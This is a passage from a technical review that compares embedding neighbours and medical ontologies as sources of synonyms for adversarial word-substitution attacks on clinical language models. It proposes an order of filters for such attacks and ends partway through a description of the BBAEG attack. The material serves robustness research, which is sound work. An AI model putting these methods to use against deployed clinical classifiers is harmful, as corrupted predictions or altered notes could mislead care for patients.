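| pyrexia | synonym | grammatical, same meaning | passes |
| fevers | plural | grammatical, nearly the same meaning | passes |
| febrile | adjective for the same concept | ungrammatical | out |
| chills | another symptom | grammatical, different meaning | passes |
| diarrhea | another symptom | grammatical, different meaning | passes |
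| afebrile | negation | ungrammatical | out |

Both sources supply "pyrexia", the best replacement, and "febrile", which the filter removes. Only the embeddings supply "chills" and "diarrhea", and the filter lets both through. "Afebrile" is harmless here because it is an adjective, but if it replaced "febrile" in "The patient was febrile", it would have the right word class and reverse the finding.

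### Seven sets of embeddings and 20 neighbours per term

Parikh and colleagues looked for words that would help them find COVID-19 symptoms in hospital notes. Their study measures how many of a medical term's embedding neighbours are synonyms, though they did not attack a model.

Five of the seven sets were token-based, meaning they treat each word as a unit. Four of these were trained on biomedical articles, one also on Wikipedia and another also on hospital notes. The fifth was a general set of GloVe embeddings trained on web pages. The other two, both versions of BioWordVec, were character-based. They build a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, so "fever" and "feverish" tend to get similar vectors.

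The researchers looked up symptoms such as "dry cough", findings such as "lung infiltrates" and disorders such as "pneumonia", and took each term's 20 nearest neighbours from each set. (They list 25 terms, but their total of 10,080 annotations corresponds to 24.) A biomedical informatician, a general internist and a second-year medical student each sorted the neighbours into ten categories, including synonyms, negations, other symptoms, diseases, broader terms, narrower terms and body parts.

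The character-based sets returned an average of 7.2 synonyms per term, or 36% of the 20 neighbours. The token-based sets averaged between 2.0 and 3.4, or 10% to 17%. With a token-based set, an attacker who picks a neighbour at random will therefore pick a word that isn't a synonym at least four times out of five.

The wrong words depended on the term:

- For symptoms, the token-based sets returned an average of 6.6 other symptoms, about a third of the list. For disorders, they returned 6.2 other disorders.
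- For "dry cough", an average of 6.4 neighbours were broader terms, such as "cough". For "high fever", the average was 5.6.
- For "lung infiltrates", more than half of the neighbours were parts of the body.
- For "hypoxia", a shortage of oxygen, an average of 2.3 neighbours were negations, such as "normoxia". Most other terms had fewer than one.

The GloVe embeddings also returned "traffic" for "congestion", an error that is easy to spot. Replacing a symptom with a different one is a worse problem for an attack, because the new sentence is grammatical and medically plausible.

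The figure of 7.2 overstates how well the character-based sets find synonyms, because Parikh and colleagues counted misspellings, short forms and other variants as synonyms, and embeddings built from letters return many of these. For example, "fevers" and "fevering" were among the closest neighbours of "fever". Substituting such words either hardly changes the text or breaks its grammar, as with the inflected forms that pass strict similarity thresholds. BioWordVec also learned from MeSH, so its results do not come from text alone.

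The token-based sets contained fewer synonyms but more distinct ones, such as "cephalea" for "headache". Not all are good replacements. Parikh and colleagues also mention "rhinorrhea" for "nasal congestion", but rhinorrhea is a runny nose, not a blocked one.

The annotators mostly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.86 and 0.99 for each pair of annotators and each group of terms. For "malaise", however, it fell to about 0.4 for two of the three pairs. Terms for vague symptoms have less clear synonyms, so an attack that replaces them would be harder to judge.

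Parikh and colleagues then searched discharge summaries for the synonyms they had collected. They found terms for fever in the records of 61% to 84% of patients, depending on the patient group. The search did not distinguish notes that reported a fever from notes that ruled one out, so these percentages do not measure accuracy.

### How many known synonyms do embeddings find?

The COVID-19 study counts the good words in each list but not the missing synonyms. Henriksson, Moen and colleagues measured both in *Synonym extraction and abbreviation expansion with ensembles of semantic spaces* (2014). They built vectors from Swedish hospital records and Swedish medical journal articles, combined four sets of vectors by adding their cosine similarities, and took the ten best candidates for each term. They checked these candidates against synonyms from the Swedish version of MeSH and an extension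 to it.

The combined lists contained 47% of the synonyms in the key. A single set built from the hospital records found 29%, and one built from the journal articles found 18%. The two kinds of text contributed mostly different words. Of the 68 synonyms that the combination found during development, 51 came only from the hospital records and three came from both.

These recall figures apply to fairly common words, because the main test included only single-word terms that occurred at least 50 times in each collection of texts. With a minimum of one occurrence, recall dropped to 17%. Rare words, including many disease names, provide little data for training an embedding.

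Precision was much lower, at 0.08, but the measure is harsh. It gives ten points for a correct word in first place, nine for second place and so on, and divides the total by the maximum of 55. If the key has only one synonym for a term, even a perfect ranking scores 10/55, or 0.18.

A check by hand gives a clearer picture. Henriksson and colleagues examined the ten candidates for each of 30 terms, 300 words in all.

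| Relation to the original term | Number of candidates |
|---|---|
| Synonym listed in the key | 10 |
| Synonym missing from the key | 29 |
| Narrower term | 15 |
| Broader term | 14 |
| Spelling variant | 3 |
| Antonym | 3 |
| None of these | 226 |

Thirteen per cent of the candidates were synonyms, which is within the range for token-based embeddings in the COVID-19 study, although the language and method differed. Candidates for "depression" included insomnia, osteoporosis and heart failure. Those for "allergy" included allergies to pollen and peanuts, and substituting either would add a fact to the patient's record. Nine of the ten candidates for "sänka", a Swedish name for a blood test, related to the word's everyday meaning, "to lower".

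#### Does the surrounding sentence help?

The embeddings in both studies give each spelling a single vector. Schumacher and Dredze (2019), in *Learning unsupervised contextual representations for medical synonym discovery*, tested models that can also use the surrounding sentence. Their data were one American hospital's notes, in which experts had linked each mention of a disorder to a concept. Differently worded mentions of the same concept counted as synonyms. For each mention in the test set, they ranked all the others by cosine similarity.

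The table gives the share of mentions whose first candidate was a synonym, and the share with at least one synonym among the first 50 candidates. Word2vec is a standard method for learning one vector per word, and ELMo is a language model that preceded BERT.

| Method | First candidate correct | A synonym in the first 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared three-letter sequences, no embeddings | 28.0% | 67.9% |
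| Word2vec | 29.2% | 69.4% |
| BERT trained on clinical notes | 39.1% | 64.9% |
| ELMo | 43.1% | 62.4% |
| ELMo with the patient's diagnosis codes | 44.7% | 63.4% |

Word2vec barely outperformed simple spelling comparison. ELMo ranked a synonym first much more often, but its longer lists missed more synonyms. The test was also easier than a real search for candidates, because it included only mentions that had a synonym in the test set, and the program chose among disorders rather than from a whole vocabulary.

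Schumacher and Dredze attribute ELMo's lead partly to its use of the sentence, but their results make this uncertain. The best version used ELMo's lowest layer, which computes a word's vector from its letters before the model combines it with the rest of the sentence. In development tests, this layer ranked a synonym first for 43.7% of mentions, against 28.5% and 21.9% for the two higher layers, which do include the sentence. However, a version of ELMo that did not use the sentence also did worse than the standard one, and the researchers could not tell which feature mattered more.

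They also sorted 400 of ELMo's wrong first choices by type.

| Type of error | Share | Original mention | First candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The terms share a word | 52% | left atrium dilated | right atrium dilated |
| Abbreviation | 19% | LVH (a thickened heart chamber) | MVP (a faulty heart valve) |
| The terms share part of a word | 16% | bradycardic (slow heartbeat) | tachycardic (fast heartbeat) |
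| No clear relation | 9% | nausea | masses |
| Similar wording, but different annotations | 5% | bleed | bleeding |

The errors in the last row are probably harmless and come from how the experts assigned concepts. Most of the others would be serious in a medical record. A part-of-speech filter would accept "tachycardic" for "bradycardic" and "right" for "left". A sentence encoder may well accept them too, since changing one word barely alters the vector of a long passage.

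### What is missing from the ontologies

Henriksson and colleagues' manual check also shows how much an ontology can leave out. The key had 33 synonyms for the 30 terms, and the embeddings found 29 more. The researchers warn that people who check their own method may be too generous. For example, they accept the suggestion "VZV" for varicella (chickenpox), although the abbreviation strictly refers to the virus that causes it.

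Ontologies often offer few names per concept. *A new synonym-substitution method to enrich the human phenotype ontology* (Taboada, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2017) used a version of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of abnormal features found in human diseases, that had 18,385 names for 10,947 concepts. That is an average of 1.68 names per concept, including the main one, so many concepts had no alternative name. The HPO listed "acute tubulointerstitial nephritis", a kidney inflammation, but not the common variant "acute interstitial nephritis". The 2025 statistics for UMLS work out to about three English entries per concept, but these include the same name from several vocabularies.

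Ontologies also have gaps in their coverage of misspellings, slang and improvised short forms. Schumacher and Dredze note that ontologies often lack the variety of wording in clinical notes, where doctors write "rib fx" for a rib fracture and "mitral regurg" for mitral regurgitation, a leaking heart valve. Embeddings can learn such forms if their training text contains them.

Chaturvedi, Mascio and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a Lexicon for Pain*, collected terms from both ontologies and embeddings. Three ontologies (UMLS, SNOMED CT and ICD-10) gave 291 distinct terms for pain, and eight sets of embeddings gave 68. The ontologies gave more largely because of phrases such as "chest pain", since the researchers accepted terms of up to two words from the ontologies but only single words from the embeddings. Before duplicates were removed, the embeddings gave 171 single words and the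 ontologies 83.

Two clinicians reviewed the combined list, which also included terms from published papers. They removed 39 terms, or about one in ten, including "fatigue" and "nausea", and added 11, which left 382. Chaturvedi and colleagues do not say how many of the removed terms came from each source. The clinicians judged whether each term was relevant to pain. This is a broader criterion than an attacker would use, because "headache" is relevant to pain without being a synonym for it.

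The terms they added included "LBP", for lower back pain. The sources may have contained it, but the researchers had deleted all words shorter than four characters. An attack with a similar clean-up rule would lose many of the abbreviations that make clinical notes distinctive.

Both sources can miss new terms. Embeddings are fixed once training ends, so a set trained in 2019 has no vector for "COVID-19". An ontology also lacks a new disease until its editors add it, but new editions of UMLS come out regularly, and an attacker can switch to the latest one.

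### Unsuitable names and wrong links

A name can have the right meaning and still look out of place. MeSH lists "2-(acetyloxy)benzoic acid" as a strict synonym of aspirin, but a nurse would not use that name in a patient's notes. Names such as "exercise, physical" and "arrest, heart" follow the word order of an index, and anatomical vocabularies also contain Latin names, such as "ren" for the kidney. Readers would notice such substitutions at once, but if a classifier mislabels text that contains them, that might still be a real error.

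Since late 2024, the ready-made UMLS files have included names that source vocabularies no longer use and names that the editors have marked for suppression. A program that takes every name under an identifier will collect these too, so they need a separate check. In the second edition of 2025, the National Library of Medicine also discontinued a selection of names for MetaMap, a program that finds UMLS concepts in text.

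UMLS sometimes lists synonyms under separate concepts, so a lookup finds only some of the names until the editors notice and merge them. Powell and colleagues reviewed 500 concepts that had disappeared from older editions and found that 156, or 31%, were synonyms of concepts still in UMLS. These figures are more than twenty years old, but the editors' task has grown since then, from about 777,000 concepts in 2002 to more than four times as many now.

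An ontology may also list a synonym that some readers would dispute. In the key that Henriksson and colleagues used, the synonym for "depression" was "nedstämdhet", which they translate as "sadness". If a model is meant to detect depressive disorders, this substitution could change the correct answer for a text.

The most damaging errors come from linking a term to the wrong concept. In UMLS, "BPD" can mean borderline personality disorder or bronchopulmonary dysplasia, a lung disease that mainly affects premature babies. If the program picks the wrong one, every synonym it returns is wrong. Even a full name can be ambiguous, since "acetaminophen" means the drug in some vocabularies and a laboratory test for the drug in others.

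Abbreviations make this a common problem. Henriksson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 81% of the UMLS abbreviations in biomedical text had more than one meaning. Standard embeddings also have this problem because they use one vector for all meanings of "BPD". Abbreviations caused 19% of the errors that Schumacher and Dredze examined.

Taboada and colleagues' results indicate how often linking fails. They tested a program that finds HPO concepts in text, using 228 medical abstracts that experts had annotated by hand. Its precision was 0.69 and its recall 0.44, so about three in ten links were wrong and more than half of the concepts were missed. Adding 745 new names to the dictionary raised precision only to 0.71 and recall only to 0.48. Newer programs may do better, and common symptoms are easier to link than the rare abnormalities in HPO. But an attack that relies on such a program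 can look up synonyms only for the terms the program recognises.

### Why clinical synonyms still need a part-of-speech filter

Names for the same concept can belong to different word classes. Taboada and colleagues describe earlier methods that compare "kidney biopsy" with "renal biopsy", remove the shared word and treat "kidney" and "renal" as synonyms. The two words have the same meaning, but "kidney" is a noun and "renal" an adjective, so replacing one with the other can make a sentence ungrammatical, as in "Her left renal is enlarged".

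The same problem occurs in Schumacher and Dredze's data, where "septic" and "sepsis" share a concept, as do "hypokinetic" and "hypokinesis" (weak movement). A patient can have sepsis but cannot "have septic". Because ontologies group names by meaning, not grammar, an attack that skips the part-of-speech filter will produce many such errors.

An ordinary part-of-speech filter also rejects some valid substitutions. "Renal function" can become "kidney function" because English allows a noun to modify another noun, but even TextFooler's lenient rule doesn't allow a noun to replace an adjective. A better rule for clinical text would allow this replacement directly before another noun. The result would still need to be checked, because "sepsis shock" is not an accepted variant of "septic shock".

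Taggers also have less context in clinical notes, which Henriksson and colleagues describe as telegraphic. A note such as "Afebrile, no cough" has no verb or articles to help a tagger identify the other words' parts of speech. The SPECIALIST Lexicon, a dictionary that comes with UMLS, can help. It records the parts of speech of single words and longer terms, according to LIMSWiki's *Unified Medical Language System*. The accompanying tools handle inflected forms, so an attack could correct a word's ending instead of rejecting the word. The National Library of Medicine's *UMLS Reference Manual* gives "treats", "treated" and "treating" as examples of these forms.

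### Terms of more than one word

Many medical terms are phrases, but the attacks described so far replace one word at a time. They cannot replace "shortness of breath" with "dyspnea", and they may damage phrases by replacing their words separately. For example, "heart attack" could become "heart assault", which loses the medical meaning even though "assault" is a plausible synonym for "attack".

The filters have the same limitation. A part-of-speech filter compares one tag with another, but "shortness of breath" has three tags and "dyspnea" has one. The filter would have to compare whole phrases instead, checking here that both terms are noun phrases. A word-similarity threshold needs one vector per term, which Schumacher and Dredze obtained by averaging the word vectors or by taking the largest value in each position. They suggest that these simple combinations explain why terms that share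 words, such as "left atrium dilated" and "right atrium dilated", look too similar.

Ranking words by deletion can mislead as well. If the attack deletes only "myocardial" from "myocardial infarction", the medical term for a heart attack, the classifier can still recognise the diagnosis from "infarction". Both words may then seem unimportant, even if the prediction depends on the diagnosis. An attack on clinical text should therefore find whole terms first, then delete and replace each as a unit.

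An ontology suits this approach because it lists phrases as names for concepts. But even an exact synonym may require other changes to the sentence. For example, replacing "short of breath" in "She is short of breath" requires the adjective "dyspneic", not the noun "dyspnea". "Pain in limb" is a valid name in ICD-10, but in a sentence it reads like an entry on a form.

Taboada and colleagues tested whether a program can create new phrases by swapping parts of existing ones. If "hearing loss" and "hearing defect" are synonyms, then "sensorineural hearing defect" should also be a synonym for "sensorineural hearing loss", a type caused by damage to the inner ear or nerve. The method produced 5,964 new phrases, but only 745 (12%) appeared in a title or abstract in MEDLINE, a database of medical papers.

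The other 88% may still be correct, since doctors may use phrases in notes that never appear in an abstract. A match doesn't prove that a phrase is correct either. "Anterior spinal fusion" passed the check only because it is part of the longer phrase "anterior spinal fusion surgery". Still, medical authors don't seem to use most phrases built from valid synonyms, so anyone building an attack should treat these phrases as doubtful until a person has read them.

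### Which source suits an attack better?

None of these studies attacks a model, and no published experiment appears to run the same attack on a clinical model with both sources. The closest evidence is Henriksson and colleagues' comparison on 30 terms. The key and the embeddings together had 62 synonyms, of which the key contained 33 and the embeddings found 39, so their coverage was similar. But the embeddings also returned 261 candidates that were not synonyms, though some were broader or narrower terms or spelling variants. The researchers had removed non-synonyms from the key by hand, and had also removed phrases, so a raw ontology would be less precise than this comparison suggests but might cover more.

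Henriksson and colleagues also mention an earlier comparison by Pedersen and colleagues, in which a measure based on word use in text did at least as well as any ontology-based measure at rating how closely medical terms are related. But an attacker needs synonyms, and closely related terms such as fever and chills can mean different things.

The kinds of error matter as much as their number. Many of an ontology's bad synonyms have the wrong part of speech, inverted word order or an odd style, and automatic filters can catch a good share of these. An embedding's typical errors, such as a different symptom or the opposite side of the body, are grammatical and fluent, and similarity scores are poor at detecting them. Ontology synonyms are therefore safer for attacks that should preserve clinical meaning, as long as the program links terms to the right concepts and excludes narrower ones. Embeddings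 are more useful for suggesting informal words for a clinician to check.

A direct test would keep the victim model, search and constraints the same, change only the source of candidate words, and ask clinicians whether each altered note still describes the same patient. Without the clinicians' judgement, embeddings might appear better only because they supply more words that aren't true synonyms.

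| | Embedding neighbours | Medical ontologies |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 10–17% of 20 neighbours in token-based sets and 36% in character-based sets (Parikh and colleagues); 13% of ten candidates (Henriksson and colleagues) | High within a correctly linked concept, but not measured for attacks; 31% of links were wrong in one test (Taboada and colleagues) |
| Coverage | Any word that is common enough in the training text, including misspellings; 47% of listed synonyms of common words in the first ten candidates | Listed names only, including many phrases; 1.68 names per concept in HPO |
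| Context | Usually one vector per spelling, so meanings mix | Separate concepts for separate meanings, but a program must choose the right one |
| Register | Follows the training text, from journal articles to hospital shorthand | Mostly formal, with some chemical, Latin, inverted and obsolete names |
| Cost | Free ready-made sets and a simple search; new sets for clinical language need access to hospital notes | A licence for UMLS, a program for entity linking, and filters for language, obsolete names and narrower concepts |

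## How can an ontology and embeddings be combined?

Researchers have used ontologies to correct embeddings, which cover more words but are less precise. Some adjust the vectors after training, and some train a classifier to check pairs of terms. Others change what a masked language model is trained to predict, or train an encoder to give all names of a concept similar vectors. Most of their tests measure whether a program can identify two names as synonyms. In an attack, the new name must also fit the sentence, which these tests rarely measure.

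### Retrofitting

Faruqui, Dodge and colleagues (2014), in *Retrofitting Word Vectors to Semantic Lexicons*, start from trained embeddings and a list of linked words. Their method pulls linked words together, as counter-fitting does, but does not push antonyms apart. If q̂ᵢ is the original vector of word i and qᵢ the adjusted one, retrofitting minimises

Ψ = Σᵢ [αᵢ |qᵢ − q̂ᵢ|² + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ |qᵢ − qⱼ|²]

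where the inner sum covers the words linked to i. The first term keeps each vector near its starting point, and the second draws linked vectors together. The algorithm visits each word in turn and sets

qᵢ = (αᵢ q̂ᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ qⱼ) / (αᵢ + Σⱼ βᵢⱼ)

Faruqui and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 1 divided by the word's number of links. The new vector then lies halfway between the word's original vector and the average of its linked words' vectors.

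Suppose that "fever" starts at (1, 0), "pyrexia" starts at (0, 1), and an ontology links them. The first update moves "fever" to (0.5, 0.5). The second moves "pyrexia" to (0.25, 0.75), halfway between its starting point and the new position of "fever". After about ten rounds, the vectors settle near (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67), and their cosine similarity has risen from 0 to 0.8. A word without links doesn't move, so retrofitting doesn't improve the vectors for hospital shorthand that the ontology lacks.

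In general English, retrofitting improved the recognition of synonyms but could damage grammatical information, depending on the links used. Links from WordNet synonyms raised GloVe's accuracy on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from 89.7% to 94.8%, but lowered it from 67.0% to 54.6% on a test of word forms, such as the relation between "walking" and "walked". Links from the Paraphrase Database brought the same gain on synonyms and lowered accuracy on word forms by only 0.4 points.

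Yu, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Retrofitting Concept Vector Representations of Medical Concepts*, applied retrofitting to UMLS. They replaced the medical terms in PubMed abstracts with concept identifiers and trained one vector per concept. Synonyms such as "fever" and "pyrexia" therefore share a vector, and retrofitting can only bring the vectors of different concepts closer together. Retrofitting raised the rank correlation with medical residents' similarity ratings from 0.639 to 0.689.

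This gain is little evidence that the method finds valid substitutes. Yu and colleagues give Lipitor and Zocor as an example of a similar pair, but these are different cholesterol drugs, and swapping them changes the prescription. The links that UMLS marks as synonymy raised the correlation only to 0.654, while links marked as something other than synonymous, broader or narrower raised it to 0.683. Even the synonymy links need checking, since one connects diarrhea with dysentery, an infection that causes it.

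### A classifier for pairs of terms

A classifier could check a word's embedding neighbours and reject those that aren't synonyms. In *Medical Synonym Extraction with Concept Space Models*, Wang, Cao and Zhou (2015) trained such a classifier in three steps.

1. They trained word2vec on 130 million sentences of medical text. Besides the usual word predictions, the model had to predict each known term's UMLS category.
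2. For each pair of terms, they combined the two vectors with their sum, difference and product. They added clues from spelling, such as the number of shared words, matching initials, and whether the terms differ only by a prefix like "un-" or "dis-".
3. A linear classifier learned from these features whether the pair was synonymous. The data consisted of 8,000 synonym pairs from UMLS and 1.6 million random pairs that served as non-synonyms.

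The classifier's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 71.0%. It was 67.9% with ordinary word2vec vectors and 66.5% with four-letter sequences instead of embeddings. Adding the spelling clues to the bare vectors raised the score by 12 points on average, while the UMLS categories added about four.

The random pairs make this an easy test because most of them are unrelated, whereas an attacker needs to reject close neighbours such as "chills" for "fever". The synonym pairs are also doubtful because Wang and colleagues counted products and their ingredients as synonyms. Their examples include "multivitamin tablet" with "vitamin A", and "Keep Alert" with "caffeine". A classifier trained on such pairs learns to accept them as synonyms.

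Wang and colleagues then ran the classifier on 11 billion pairs, and it proposed more than 3 million new synonym pairs. It recovered 42% of a held-out set of known synonyms, but they left measuring the precision of the new pairs for later work. Precision may well be lower than in the test, because synonyms are probably much rarer among the 11 billion pairs than in the test data, where one pair in 200 was a synonym pair.

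Later classifiers learned directly from shared concept identifiers. *UBERT* (Wijesiriwardene, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) cites an F1 score of 94.8% for an earlier network on pairs of UMLS names, and its own BERT-based model did better. The 94.8% isn't comparable with the 71.0% because the data differ. These models predict whether the UMLS editors would group two names. Their input doesn't include the sentence where a name appears, so a pair they accept, such as "kidney" and its Latin name "ren", counts as synonymous in every context.

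### UmlsBERT and the masked-word objective

A masked language model does work with sentences. When BERT trains on a sentence with "lungs" hidden, only "lungs" counts as correct. In Michalopoulos, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *UmlsBERT*, every word in the model's vocabulary that shares a concept identifier with the hidden word counts as correct, so "lung" and "pulmonary" do too. The loss for one hidden word is

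loss = −Σᵢ [hᵢ log yᵢ + (1 − hᵢ) log(1 − yᵢ)]

where yᵢ is the model's score for vocabulary word i, between 0 and 1, and hᵢ is 1 if that word shares the identifier and 0 otherwise. A phrase such as "shortness of breath" cannot be a correct answer because it isn't a single entry in the vocabulary.

For an attacker, this objective has an awkward side effect: it rewards "pulmonary" in "The lungs are clear", where only a noun fits.

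Michalopoulos and colleagues trained the model on intensive care notes. Its accuracy on MedNLI, a medical dataset similar to SNLI, was 83.0%, compared with 81.2% for the clinical BERT model it started from. The score for finding medical problems, tests and treatments in hospital notes rose from 87.7% to 88.6%. Neither task tests synonyms directly, and the evidence on synonyms is a short list of nearest neighbours.

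| Word | UmlsBERT's two nearest neighbours | Use as a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| feet | foot, pedal | wrong number; wrong word class |
| kidney | ren, liver | Latin name; a different organ |
| mass | lump, masses | good; wrong number |
| bleeding | bleed, hem | good in some sentences; only part of a word |

"Pedal" shares a concept with "feet", but it is an adjective, as in "pedal edema" (swelling of the feet), so it cannot replace "feet" in "Both feet are swollen". The older clinical model listed "legs" instead of "pedal". "Legs" fits the sentence grammatically but names another part of the body. UmlsBERT therefore finds more names for the same concept, but not necessarily more usable substitutes.

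A later test suggests that even the first gain is small. *A Hybrid Approach to Measure Semantic Relatedness in Biomedical Concepts* (Kalyan and Sangeetha, 2021) compared models on residents' similarity ratings from the same benchmark Yu and colleagues used. The correlation was 0.30 for UmlsBERT, 0.27 for its starting model and 0.52 for SapBERT, an encoder trained on names. Applying retrofitting to a sentence encoder built from SapBERT raised its correlation from 0.585 to 0.671. Combining the methods can therefore help, at least for rating similarity.

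### Encoders that place names together

SapBERT, from Liu, Shareghi and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Alignment Pretraining for Biomedical Entity Representations*, learns from 11.8 million pairs of UMLS names that share an identifier. Many pairs are easy, such as "hydroxychloroquine" and the variant "hydroxychlorochin". The training therefore concentrates on hard cases, in which a name of another concept lies closer than a name of the same concept by at least a set margin. An example of a hard pair is "hydroxychloroquine" and its brand name, "Plaquenil". For each name i in a batch, the loss is

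(1/α) log(1 + Σₙ exp(α(Sᵢₙ − ε))) + (1/β) log(1 + Σₚ exp(−β(Sᵢₚ − ε)))

S is the cosine similarity, n runs over names of other concepts, p runs over names of the same concept, and α, β and ε are constants. The first part grows when a name of another concept is too similar, and the second grows when a name of the same concept is not similar enough. Unlike retrofitting, this method changes the encoder, so it can also embed names that are not in UMLS.

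*Biomedical Entity Representations with Synonym Marginalization* (Sung, Jeon and colleagues, 2020) presents BioSyn, which learns from terms that experts have linked to concepts in real texts. It scores a term against each name in the dictionary by adding the similarity of their embeddings to a weighted score for shared letter sequences. It then takes 20 candidate names and maximises the total probability of those that belong to the right concept. Suppose the candidates for "motrin" are "ibuprofen" with a probability of 0.5, "advil" with 0.2 and "naproxen" with 0.3. The first two name the same drug, so the total is 0.7 and the loss is −log 0.7, or 0.36. Training therefore doesn't require choosing which of the two is the better match. BioSyn also updates the candidates as the encoder improves, which brings in wrong names that are harder to distinguish from the right ones.

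The table shows how often each model's first choice was the right concept in three entity-linking tests from Liu and colleagues' paper. The tests cover diseases in research abstracts (NCBI), all kinds of medical concepts in abstracts (MedMentions), and medical terms in social media posts (COMETA).

| Model | NCBI | MedMentions | COMETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 72.1% | 43.9% | 40.6% |
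| UmlsBERT | 77.0% | 36.1% | 44.6% |
| PubMedBERT | 77.8% | 43.9% | 46.8% |
| PubMedBERT with SapBERT's training | 92.0% | 50.8% | 65.9% |
| BioSyn | 91.1% | out of memory | 71.3% |

SapBERT performed as well as BioSyn on diseases without using the test's own training data, which BioSyn needs. Much of BioSyn's accuracy comes from comparing spelling. Using only its letter score, BioSyn still found the right concept for 87.6% of terms on NCBI.

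Both methods map a name to a concept. To get substitutes, an attacker then has to look up the concept's other names, and for "feet" these again include "pedal". A SapBERT score cannot filter out such names, because SapBERT is trained to place names for the same concept close together.

These encoders are more useful for extending the ontology. An attacker could run them on every term in a collection of hospital notes and add each term to the list for the concept they link it to. This could supply the informal words that UMLS lacks. But if hospital shorthand is as hard to link as social media posts, SapBERT would assign about a third of these terms to the wrong concept.

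### What encoders achieve in 2025 and 2026

The older results look weaker in newer tests. BioSyn's accuracy on NCBI was 91.1% in the original paper, but 79.9% when Garda and Leser (2026), in *BELXTR*, retrained it on a standardised benchmark. It was 71.4% on a version of the test without repeated terms or terms that overlap with the training data. This last figure is the most relevant for an attacker who wants to link unfamiliar terms.

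Garda and Leser's own model stores a vector for each piece of a word instead of one for the whole term. It finds the best match for each piece and averages the similarities, which preserves differences such as that between "α2-" and "β2-microglobulin". It also uses the surrounding text. The model linked 82.3% of gene terms correctly, compared with 57.9% for a single-vector model. On the strict disease test, however, it reached 73.9%, only 2.5 points more than BioSyn. Using GPT-4o to select from the model's ten best candidates raised this to 75.4%, and a newer language model might do better.

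Matching terms to concepts by spelling also remains competitive with using embeddings. In *MedPath* (2025), matching letter sequences ranked the right concept first for 51.5% of terms, compared with 48.1% for the embedding model SapBERT, although SapBERT more often had the right concept among its top five candidates.

Context matters most for ambiguous terms such as "AS", which can mean aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, or ankylosing spondylitis, a disease of the spine. SapBERT encodes only the name, so it cannot tell the two apart. In *SynCABEL*, Remaki, Gérardin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 to read the sentence and write out the right concept, using a larger model to generate extra training sentences. The resulting model linked 75.4% of the terms in MedMentions correctly, compared with 51.1% for SapBERT and 64.6% for SapBERT's multilingual version. On Spanish clinical case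 reports, their closest test to hospital notes, it reached 67.0%. These figures are somewhat inflated because nearly all the systems were given each term's broad category in advance. However, some of the errors are probably harmless, since UMLS contains duplicate concepts.

Training an encoder on medical data also changes which substitutes would pass a similarity threshold. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), the cosine similarity between "RCC" and "renal cell carcinoma" was 0.06 with a small general-purpose encoder and 0.74 with a medical one. A filter based on the general encoder would reject this correct abbreviation. The medical encoder also scored "arm" and "upper extremity" at 0.90, so a high score does not guarantee an exact synonym.

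An encoder trained only on names performs poorly on whole sentences. In *BioLORD-2023*, Remy, Demuynck and Demeester (2023) report that SapBERT scored 80.3% on SICK, a general test of sentence similarity, while an earlier version of their own encoder, which also learned from definitions, scored 89.3%. Training on deliberately altered definitions may also help. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026) tested how often a general encoder ranks a correct definition above a negated one. It scored 0.470 before training, slightly below chance (0.5), and 0.980 after training on synonyms, definitions and altered definitions. Similar training might help a medical encoder separate "febrile" from "afebrile", but their data came from general dictionaries.

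### An order of filters for clinical substitutes

None of the four methods returns words that are ready to use. A practical attack would use an encoder to find the concept, take its names from the ontology, and then filter them, starting with the filters that need the least compute. The table gives one possible order.

| Step | An error it should prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Link the term to a concept | treating "AS" as a spinal disease in a note about a heart valve | Tested, mostly on research abstracts |
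| List the concept's names and drop narrower, obsolete and ambiguous ones | replacing "aspirin" with "Ecotrin" | Partly tested: classifiers reproduce the UMLS grouping well, but this does not show which names suit a sentence |
| Match word class and number | "Both pedal are swollen" | Tested on general English, together with other filters |
| Check fluency | "The left ren is enlarged" | Tested on newspaper sentences |
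| Ask a clinician to review the result | a change in what the note says about the patient | Clinicians have reviewed synonym lists, which is an easier task |

Even if the program corrects word endings, some words will have no substitute left. For "feet", the candidate "pedal" is the wrong part of speech, and making "foot" plural only restores "feet".

The fluency check is likely to remove many names. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues found that 56% of the words in UMLS do not occur in a large collection of biomedical articles. The language model should be trained on hospital notes, since one trained on ordinary prose may filter out normal clinical shorthand and keep a textbook term that no doctor would write there.

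Some errors will pass every automatic step. UMLS links "blood in stool" to "hematochezia", and both are noun phrases that fit "The patient reported blood in stool". But doctors usually reserve "hematochezia" for fresh, visible blood, so the substitution may narrow the diagnosis. A clinician has to judge whether that matters for the task. In *ClinicalMC* (2026), three clinicians refined synonym lists proposed by ten language models, but the lists were used to score diagnoses, not to rewrite notes.

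The studies described here do not test the five steps together. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) has a suitable design in Chinese. It used GPT-4o to write sentences in which a medical synonym replaces the original term, some of which keep the original meaning and some of which change it. An English version based on real notes, with clinicians as judges, could show how many good and bad substitutes each filter removes.

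## What do synonym substitutions do to clinical language models?

Clinical language models do worse when medical terms are replaced with other names. The reported losses range from a few percentage points to more than half the original score, partly because the studies differ in design. Some use attacks that search for the most damaging replacements, while others swap names by a fixed rule regardless of the model's answers, which is closer to ordinary variation in wording. In both kinds of study, many of the replacements are not true synonyms.

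### An attack built for medical text

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) combines ontology synonyms with a masked language model. The models it attacks classify sentences by whether they mention an adverse drug event, meaning harm from a medicine. One dataset consists of tweets and the other of sentences from published case reports.

The attack first finds drug and disease names and links them to the drug database DrugBank or the medical vocabulary MeSH. Like TextFooler, it then ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the model's prediction, and tries three kinds of change.

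1. **Synonyms.** It replaces a drug or disease name with other names from the ontology, treating a name of several words as one unit. For any other word, it hides the word and takes BERT's ten most likely fillers. A part-of-speech filter and a sentence encoder remove some of these.
2. **Spelling.** If no synonym changes the prediction, it shuffles characters in the word or adds characters at the start or end.
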